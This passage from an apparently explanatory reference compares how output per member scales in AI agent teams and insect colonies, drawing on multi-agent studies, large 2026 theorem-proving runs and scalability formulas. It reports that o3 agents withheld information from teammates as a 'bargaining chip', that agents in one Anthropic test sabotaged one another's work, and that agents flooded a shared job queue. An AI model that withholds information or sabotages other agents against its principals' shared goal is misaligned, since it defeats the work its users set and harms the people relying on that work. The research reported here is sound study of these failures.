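separate answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to those in the question. With three rounds and an *r* of 0.5, five agents cost as much as 35 separate answers, ten cost as much as 120, and twenty cost as much as 440. The last term grows with the number of pairs, like the term that eventually makes output fall in the Universal Scalability Law.

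### Sharing a budget or adding to it

Researchers can enlarge an AI team either by dividing a fixed budget among more agents, as Kim and colleagues did with a budget of steps, or by giving each new agent its own budget.

Suppose a task takes 40 steps in strict order and the total budget is 100 steps. One agent can finish it, but four agents with 25 steps each can finish only if they hand over the work without losing much. If each of the four has 100 steps, the team can finish easily, although three of its members may add nothing.

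The two tests can also give very different scaling exponents for equally good teams. If four agents share one agent's budget and together match that agent's output, output per agent falls by three-quarters and the exponent is 0, even though no computation was wasted. If each of the four has a full budget and the team does no better than one agent, the exponent is also 0, but three-quarters of the computation was wasted.

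Experiments that give each added agent its own budget more closely match the question about colony size, since an extra ant brings her own labour. Experiments that divide a fixed budget among the agents are more useful to a developer deciding how to spend a set amount.

Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. They base this on a fitted curve in which the number of turns rises with roughly the 1.7 power of the number of agents. But they fitted it to the averages of their five designs, which had at most four agents each, so the curve mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of switching to designs that use more turns.

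The study's direct test of team size was small, covering two of the models in teams of up to nine agents, and its results do not fit a limit of three or four agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams did best at a smaller size, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents.

### Teams of one to eight

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) increased the team from one agent to eight, one at a time. All the agents in a team used the same model but had different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and then the first agent gave the team's answer.

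Each new agent took its own turns, so larger teams used much more computation. Counting a message again each time an agent read it, a team of four had read 66 messages by the last turn, and a team of eight had read 276.

Li and colleagues report that as the team grew, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell for the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Accuracy only declined for the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

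Larger teams produce longer conversations, which are harder for a model to use, and this alone could explain the fall in accuracy. To test this, Li and colleagues added neutral filler so that every team had the same amount of text to read. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight, so length alone does not explain the curve. The inverted U also appeared in two of three subjects when Llama 3.1 70B ran in AutoGen, a framework for conversations among agents. In the third subject, philosophy, accuracy declined steadily from two agents to eight.

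These curves depend on very few questions. Li and colleagues used 17 per subject and ran each team three times, so each team gave 51 answers per subject. The three algebra results for Qwen2.5 are 31, 37 and 33 correct answers. Repeating the same 17 questions does little to show whether the pattern would hold for others. In AutoGen, accuracy in algebra dropped from 75% to 50% when a sixth agent joined the team. One extra agent is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so some of the drop is probably noise.

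The claim of a general inverted U is also partly circular, because Li and colleagues apply it only to teams that match or beat a single agent at two or more sizes. This excludes most cases of steady decline. Their results are better evidence that adding agents can hurt performance, even when each agent has its own budget, than that teams have a typical best size. For example, Llama 3.1 70B was 27 percentage points less accurate on logical reasoning with eight agents than with one.

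### Agents that repeat one another

An extra agent adds little if it reasons the same way as the others. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure of how many different lines of reasoning a team has, called the number of effective channels.

They first turn each agent's answer into a list of numbers, so that one can treat it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. They then put the similarity of every pair of answers in a table and calculate how evenly the answers spread over different directions. If the table's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the number of effective channels is

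*K*\* = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ λ log₂ λ

*K*\* ranges from 1, when all the answers have a similarity of 1, to the number of agents, when all the answers are unrelated. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 channels. Sixteen answers that all have a similarity of 0.9 to one another count as only 1.76, less than two unrelated answers, which count as 2.

Adding lines of reasoning gives diminishing returns, even when each one is different. In Yang and colleagues' simple model, each new channel supplies a fixed share of the information still missing. If that share is half, one channel supplies 50% of the total, two supply 75% and three supply 87.5%.

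Yang and colleagues tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions, using Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Teams of identical agents improved little once they had about four members. Sixteen identical agents that voted were right 65.3% of the time. Two agents with different models and instructions were right 67.7% of the time, and larger mixed teams reached 76.9%.

Some of the gain from mixing may come from better models rather than variety. The figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, while a mixed team can benefit from whichever model is best at a question. Comparing mixed teams with the best single model on each set of questions would be a harder test.

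Other experiments found less benefit from mixing models. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B. The two models were less likely to make mistakes on the same questions, but mixing them improved voting by only 0.3 points.

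The measure also counts differences that may not matter, such as different wordings of the same idea or different mistakes. On one set of science questions, giving debating agents different instructions raised *K*\* from 1.20 to 1.35 but slightly lowered accuracy. Using different models raised *K*\* only to 1.25 but improved accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Accuracy has a ceiling

Most of these experiments measure output as the percentage of right answers, which cannot exceed 100%. A colony can in principle always raise more brood, but a team that is already right 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points. In the test with filler text, for example, Qwen2.5 72B got 50 of 51 philosophy answers right with four agents, so a larger team could have got only one more right.

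The accuracy curve therefore has to flatten, even if each extra agent is as useful as before. Suppose agents answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, each agent is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Agents voting | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Going from 5 agents to 15 adds 11 percentage points of accuracy, while going from 15 to 25 adds only 3, but each step removes about two-thirds of the remaining mistakes. Returns therefore seem to diminish when measured by accuracy gained, but not when measured by the share of remaining mistakes removed. If mistakes have serious consequences, the last ten agents may be well worth adding.

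Dividing accuracy by the number of agents is even more misleading. If a single agent is right half the time, a team can at most double its accuracy, so the scaling exponent for a team of 16 cannot exceed 0.25, however well the agents work together.

The choice of scale can even change whether teams or single agents appear to do better. On the software tasks in Kim and colleagues' study, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that centralised teams scored 1.7 percentage points lower than single agents on average. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the same teams scored slightly higher, mainly because one weak model, GPT-5 nano, went from 5% alone to 35% in a team.

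A performance ceiling could explain some of the levelling off in these experiments, but not the losses in Minecraft crafting or the decline in Li and colleagues' larger teams, because a ceiling does not make results worse.

### From ten agents to twenty

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) avoided most of this problem by counting completed tasks. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request information and send what others requested. Sharing carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

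In the main experiment, ten agents worked for 20 rounds. A simple program that always asked, always shared and always submitted finished tasks immediately completed 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 20 agents, each with its own turns and tasks, and the maximum roughly doubled, to 400.

The table gives average results for the eight models. The last column shows the scaling exponent that each pair of totals implies.

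| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Per agent, 10 | Per agent, 20 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 13.2 | 10.2 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 4.1 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.80 |
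| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.19 |

Seven of the eight models completed more tasks with 20 agents than with 10, but output per agent fell in six. The fall was clearly larger than the variation between runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The larger game was hardly more difficult in itself, since the simple program completed 20.4 tasks per agent with 10 agents and 20.0 with 20. Two team sizes are too few to show the shape of each model's curve.

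Yadav and colleagues emphasise a steeper decline. They define pipeline efficiency as the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had all the information, and report that for Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 99.8% with ten agents to 73.2% with 20. These two figures seem to measure different things. Dividing 292.6 completed tasks by the maximum of 400 gives 73.2%, and the same calculation reproduces the 20-agent figures for the other seven models. Calculated this way, the ten-agent figure is 80.5%, so the fall is about 7 percentage points, not 27.

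More communication did not prevent the decline. Messages per task rose from 3.1 with ten agents to 4.3 with twenty for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 3.5 to 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Some teams did badly at both sizes because their agents withheld information. A team of ten o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered every request, but only 15% when the program made the requests and the agents had to answer them. The o3 agents used the language of withholding or bargaining, such as calling information a "bargaining chip", in 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled the team's output.

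The o3 agents' output per agent was slightly higher in the team of twenty than in the team of ten, but the share of requests they answered fell from 60% to 51%. The rise in output is therefore not a sign that they cooperated better in the larger team.

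## 2026: large AI teams and how far the comparison with colonies holds

Most controlled experiments with AI agents have used teams of 20 or fewer. In the second half of 2026, developers reported on teams of dozens, a thousand and ten thousand agents, nearly all working on mathematics. These teams solved very hard problems, but hardly anyone gave the same problem to a smaller team with the same model and tools. The results are therefore much better evidence that large teams can work than of how output per agent changes with team size.

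### One theorem, dozens of agents and then a thousand

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer can check, written in the programming language Lean. Dozens of agents produced it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens.

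Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as built around a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which statements still needed proving.

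In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. The agents used a third as many output tokens as before, and their proof was a seventh as long.

A scaling exponent calculated from the two runs would not isolate the effect of team size, because too much else changed. The second team's thousand agents ran a newer model, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. They also worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. The second team was 9.2 times as fast, so the exponent would be 0.74 if the first team had 50 agents, 0.60 if "dozens" meant 25, and 0.92 if it meant 90.

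The token counts are a little more informative. The first team wrote about 6,300 tokens per second in total, and the second about 19,000. If the first team had fewer than 100 agents, the average agent in the second team wrote less than a third as fast as the average agent in the first. Some agents may have been waiting for Lean to check their work or for the lead agent to assign them more.

The second run's output would cost about $80,000 at $40 per million output tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tokens the agents read would cost extra.

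### Larger and longer projects

| Project | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | |
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion |

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a plan. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 100 milestones and 715 papers and books behind the project. People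 had therefore done some of the division of work that a large team would otherwise have to do itself.

The largest team worked on whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that they can. Nearly 100 agents had already answered a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a better version of the model partway through.

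OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

Ten thousand agents solved the problem, but nobody knows whether one thousand would have solved it in a week, or at all. We cannot tell from the Euler result, because that problem was easier.

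### Comparisons with smaller teams

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents at building web applications. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. Teams and single agents differed significantly in score for only one of the four combinations of model and reasoning effort, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI notes that one could pay for more reasoning by a single agent instead of a team.

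In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the size of a team from 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. They treat eight agents as the most efficient size.

That conclusion does not follow, because the total number of tokens rose throughout. Suppose an application takes 64 + 4*n* + *n*² thousand tokens to build with *n* agents. One agent uses 69 thousand tokens, eight use 160 thousand (20 thousand each), and 32 use 1,216 thousand (38 thousand each). Eight agents use the fewest tokens per agent, yet one agent working alone would need less than half as many in total. A low figure per agent may only mean that each agent had little to do. The measure also leaves out quality and speed, which Wu and colleagues assess separately.

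They then tested a more structured team, in which a coordinator assigns specialised jobs and combines the results. The agents talk to each other directly only when one job depends on another. This team produced work about as good as that of rival designs and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for rising returns. Agents shared a directory of notes while solving unfamiliar puzzles. A team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately, and this advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could. But separate agents sometimes did better when computing power was short or progress was hard to measure.

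A team's advantage over separate agents can grow with its size even as its output per agent falls. Suppose separate agents have to quadruple in number to solve twice as many puzzles, and that a team of 5 solves as many as 20 separate agents while a team of 33 solves as many as 198. The larger team then solves about 3.1 times as many puzzles as the smaller one with 6.6 times as many agents, so output per agent falls by about half. In the real experiment, the team of 33 solved only 8% of the tasks.

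Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared two groups of agents looking for security flaws in software. One was a team of 45 agents that shared a forum, and in the other each agent worked alone. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 10 flaws per million tokens against 3. But roughly half of the team's finds were in code that the separate agents had no instructions to search. Without those, the rates are about 5 and 3 per million, which Anthropic regards as comparable.

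In another of Anthropic's tests, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours writing a fantasy game. The share of proposed changes that were accepted into the game fell as teams grew, steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while its agents really shared files. All the games were bad, so a high acceptance rate didn't mean the game was good.

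### Waiting and keeping up

Two things can explain why extra members add less. One is that some work has to happen one step at a time. Suppose this is a fraction α of a job, and the rest divides perfectly among the agents. If one agent takes an hour, *n* agents take α + (1 − α)/*n* hours, so they work *n*/(1 + α(*n* − 1)) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, from 1967. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* explains that if 5% of a task has to happen in order, no number of workers can do it more than 20 times as fast.

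The Universal Scalability Law, which Neil Gunther developed for computer systems, adds β*n*(*n* − 1) to the denominator in Amdahl's law to account for the work of keeping members consistent with one another. In agent teams, α covers any wait for a shared resource, such as a file, a machine or a lead agent.

Better organisation changes both numbers, with different effects.

| α | β | Best team size | Output at that size | Output with 1,000 members |
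|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 31 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.025 | 0.001 | 31 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 308 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.00001 | 315 | 88.5 | 62.6 |

Reducing α raises the peak but barely changes the team size at which it occurs. That size becomes much larger when β is reduced, though α still limits how high the peak can be. A team of 1,000 needs both to be very small.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had a severe problem with agents waiting for one another. The agents took turns by locking shared material, and some failed to release their locks. According to a summary of Cursor's experience, *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. If waiting caused all of the loss, α was between 0.30 and 0.47. Results from a single team size are not enough to tell how much of the loss came from waiting and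 how much from β.

Cursor later organised its agents around a tree of tasks. In a test that involved rebuilding the database program SQLite with the model Grok 4.5, the new team reached 80% in four hours, while the old one "spiraled", in Cursor's word, and had to stop before its second hour. The new design did better with every combination of models. Cursor also found that agents duplicated work and got in each other's way when they had too little structure, while too much made the system fragile.

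Mathematical proofs show how organisation can reduce α. A team at Tsinghua University has been checking part of the simple-groups classification with a system called FormaTheoria. Han (韩, 2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that one of the system's proofs has 30,298 statements, and that the longest chain in which each statement depends on the one before has 458. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depends on, an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times as fast as one agent. Running independent tasks in parallel made the real system 4.2 times as fast. When changes could affect everything, the system makes them one at a time, which avoids conflicts but adds to the waiting.

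However, agents don't always have to wait for the whole chain, because they can use a statement once it is written down, even if no one has proved it yet. Prove2Me made this easier by keeping statements and proofs in separate files.

Martin and colleagues reduced waiting more simply, by giving each agent in the 1,000-agent run its own virtual machine. When agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart.

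They also gave the agents a shared database for claiming tasks, leaving notes and recording finished work. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, too many to keep up to date by message. Sending everything through the lead would need only 999 links, but the lead could become a bottleneck. If it spent one minute on each helper, a single round would take nearly 17 of the 28.7 hours. A lead therefore reduces β at the risk of raising α, unless helpers can find some of their own work in a shared record.

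OpenAI's agents can't have kept one another up to date pair by pair either. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, or about 270 per agent for a team of 10,000, and a team that size has about 50 million pairs of agents.

Better models can also reduce these coordination problems. In one of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to combine facts that only some members knew. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

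### Robots on a crowded floor

Teams of robots lose output in the same two ways. Suppose robots carry objects to a single drop-off point, each trip takes five minutes, and unloading takes 15 seconds. The point can handle four loads a minute, so about 21 robots keep it fully busy and any more join the queue. If robots also have to steer around one another, every trip gets longer as the floor fills up, and adding robots can reduce the total delivered.

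Hamann and Reina's work and the 2025 paper on allocating swarm robots are both mainly about models, so they support the logic of the formula more than any particular values of α and β. The practical gains from using fewer robots per task can still be large. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.001, the formula predicts that 60 robots on one task produce 8.0 units, while 30 on each of two similar tasks produce 18.1 in total. If there is only one task and 100 robots, leaving 69 of them idle raises output from 6.3 to 9.0.

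### What agent teams and colonies have in common

The comparison below is this reference's own reasoning, except where it names an author.

Only some agent teams have conflicts of interest like those in insect colonies. Paper wasps that found a nest together compete to inherit it, which may be why output per female falls so clearly in their groups. Agents that share a developer and a goal are more like workers that cannot breed, since none gains by saving effort for later. They may still withhold information, as the o3 agents did, but that is a failure to follow the shared goal.

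Agents that serve different people do have conflicting interests. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents in four everyday settings, including sharing a budget and placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget.

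Anthropic provoked a much sharper conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Rivalry among agents therefore depends on the model as well as the instructions, and both are easier to change than a paper wasp's stake in inheriting the nest.

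Partial measures of output are misleading for both insect colonies and AI teams. Brood counts omit stored food and adult reproductives, while code is counted whether or not anyone needed it. If the first Fermat team had 50 members, it wrote 260,000 lines of Lean per agent, compared with about 1,900 for the team of 1,000. By that measure, output per agent was more than 99% lower in the larger team, even though both teams proved the same theorem and a shorter proof is usually better.

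Agents also queue, but their waits often get longer as the team grows, because more agents compete for one machine or one lead. In Jeanne's wasps, larger colonies had shorter waits because the number of builders grew along with the number of foragers. Agent teams might gain from size in the same way if the number of checkers, machines and coordinators grew with the rest of the team.

Wasps also respond to a queue more usefully than the agents did in one of Anthropic's experiments. When builders refuse their pulp, wasp foragers collect less of it. The agents, which had to share a job queue and had no other way to coordinate, wrote programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. The agents had no mechanism like the one that *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* proposes for ants, in which active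 ants make one another inactive, which would stop a whole colony from rushing into the same behavior.

A colony's reserve of idle workers has only a weak counterpart in teams of AI agents. Idle ants eat, but they may be worth feeding because a colony needs weeks to raise replacements. A developer can start another copy of an agent almost at once, so there is little reason to keep spares running. An idle agent also generates no tokens, though its machine may still cost money. Spare computing capacity is closer to a colony's reserve, because building more takes much longer than starting an agent.

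Colonies and AI teams differ most in what it takes to add a member. A colony has to raise each worker from an egg and feed it, whereas a developer trains a model once and can then run many copies. Nearly all the cost of an extra agent therefore comes from running it, and part of that cost arises because the other agents have to read what it writes. Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax", because agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it when they do.

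Communication between agents can be expensive. SoluTerminal (2026), in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*, found that turns started by another agent's message accounted for 57% of one small company's spending on Claude in a week. Some of those turns presumably did useful work, so the figure doesn't measure waste. But their median context was about 500,000 tokens, which would cost $4 to read at Fable 5.2's list price, before any discount for text the model has already processed.

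An important difference, with no good parallel in insects, is that AI agents can duplicate each other's work and gain almost nothing. A second agent that proves the same lemma as the first adds very little, whereas a second ant that brings home the same kind of seed doubles the colony's food. Trammell (2026) makes this point about research in general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, noting that two copies of the same blueprint are no more useful than one.

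Agents are especially likely to duplicate work because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. But a useful discovery by one agent can help all the others without being used up, unlike a seed, which feeds only one larva. Park and colleagues explain the success of their teams by this sharing of discoveries.

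### One large collective or several

If output per member rises with group size, one large collective should produce more than many small ones with the same total membership. If total output scales as size to the power of 1.2, for example, merging two equal groups raises their combined output by 15%. The larger group could use its extra output to buy more computing power and grow further, which would widen the gap. Shared discoveries are the most plausible reason to expect this among AI agents, since a larger group has more members to make each discovery and more to use it.

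If output per member falls as a group grows, dividing the members into several groups raises total output. When a group's output scales with its size to the power of 0.8, splitting it in half raises the total by 15%, and dividing 10,000 members into 100 groups of 100 multiplies it by 2.5. If returns first rise and then fall, the best group size is the one with the highest output *per member*, which is smaller than the size with the highest total. For example, if each agent produces 3 units in a group of 20 and 2 units in a group of 100, the large group produces 200 units, but five groups of 20 produce 300.

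This arithmetic works only if the groups' outputs can be added together. If five teams prove the same theorem, the total output is still one theorem, but having five teams try can make a proof more likely. If each has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, so a single large team would need a better chance than that to be the stronger choice. The five teams' combined chance would be lower if they ran the same model and made the same mistakes.

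OpenAI combined the two approaches. It divided its agents into groups, told some to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. Separating the groups preserved different strategies, while sharing ideas kept some of the benefit of size. But the group that found the solution was itself very large, so this isn't evidence that small groups are enough.

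Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit for solving harder problems shrinks very quickly. Naam accepts that the data are limited and that better ways to divide problems could change this. Trammell thinks that current tools limit how many researchers, human or AI, can work usefully at once, and that better tools raise the limit. On this view, whether adding agents keeps speeding up research depends on how fast that limit rises.

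Trammell also proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, then repeating the test with better coordination tools. This would be much closer than the Fermat runs to the experiments in which Harbo set the size of each bee colony.

Even if its members each produce less, a large collective could prevail by surviving better, as large colonies of some insects do. Suppose each member of a small group produces 1 unit a year, and half of the small groups fail every year. Each member of a large group produces only 0.8 units, but the group has a 90% chance of surviving each year. After three years, the expected output per original member is 0.125 units a year in the small groups and 0.58 in the large one. For AI agents, failure could mean losing money, computing power or access to a model.

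If ten small groups fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts three years is 74%, about the same as for the large group. Most of the protection from having ten groups would disappear if they all depended on the same model or data center, because one fault could then stop them all.
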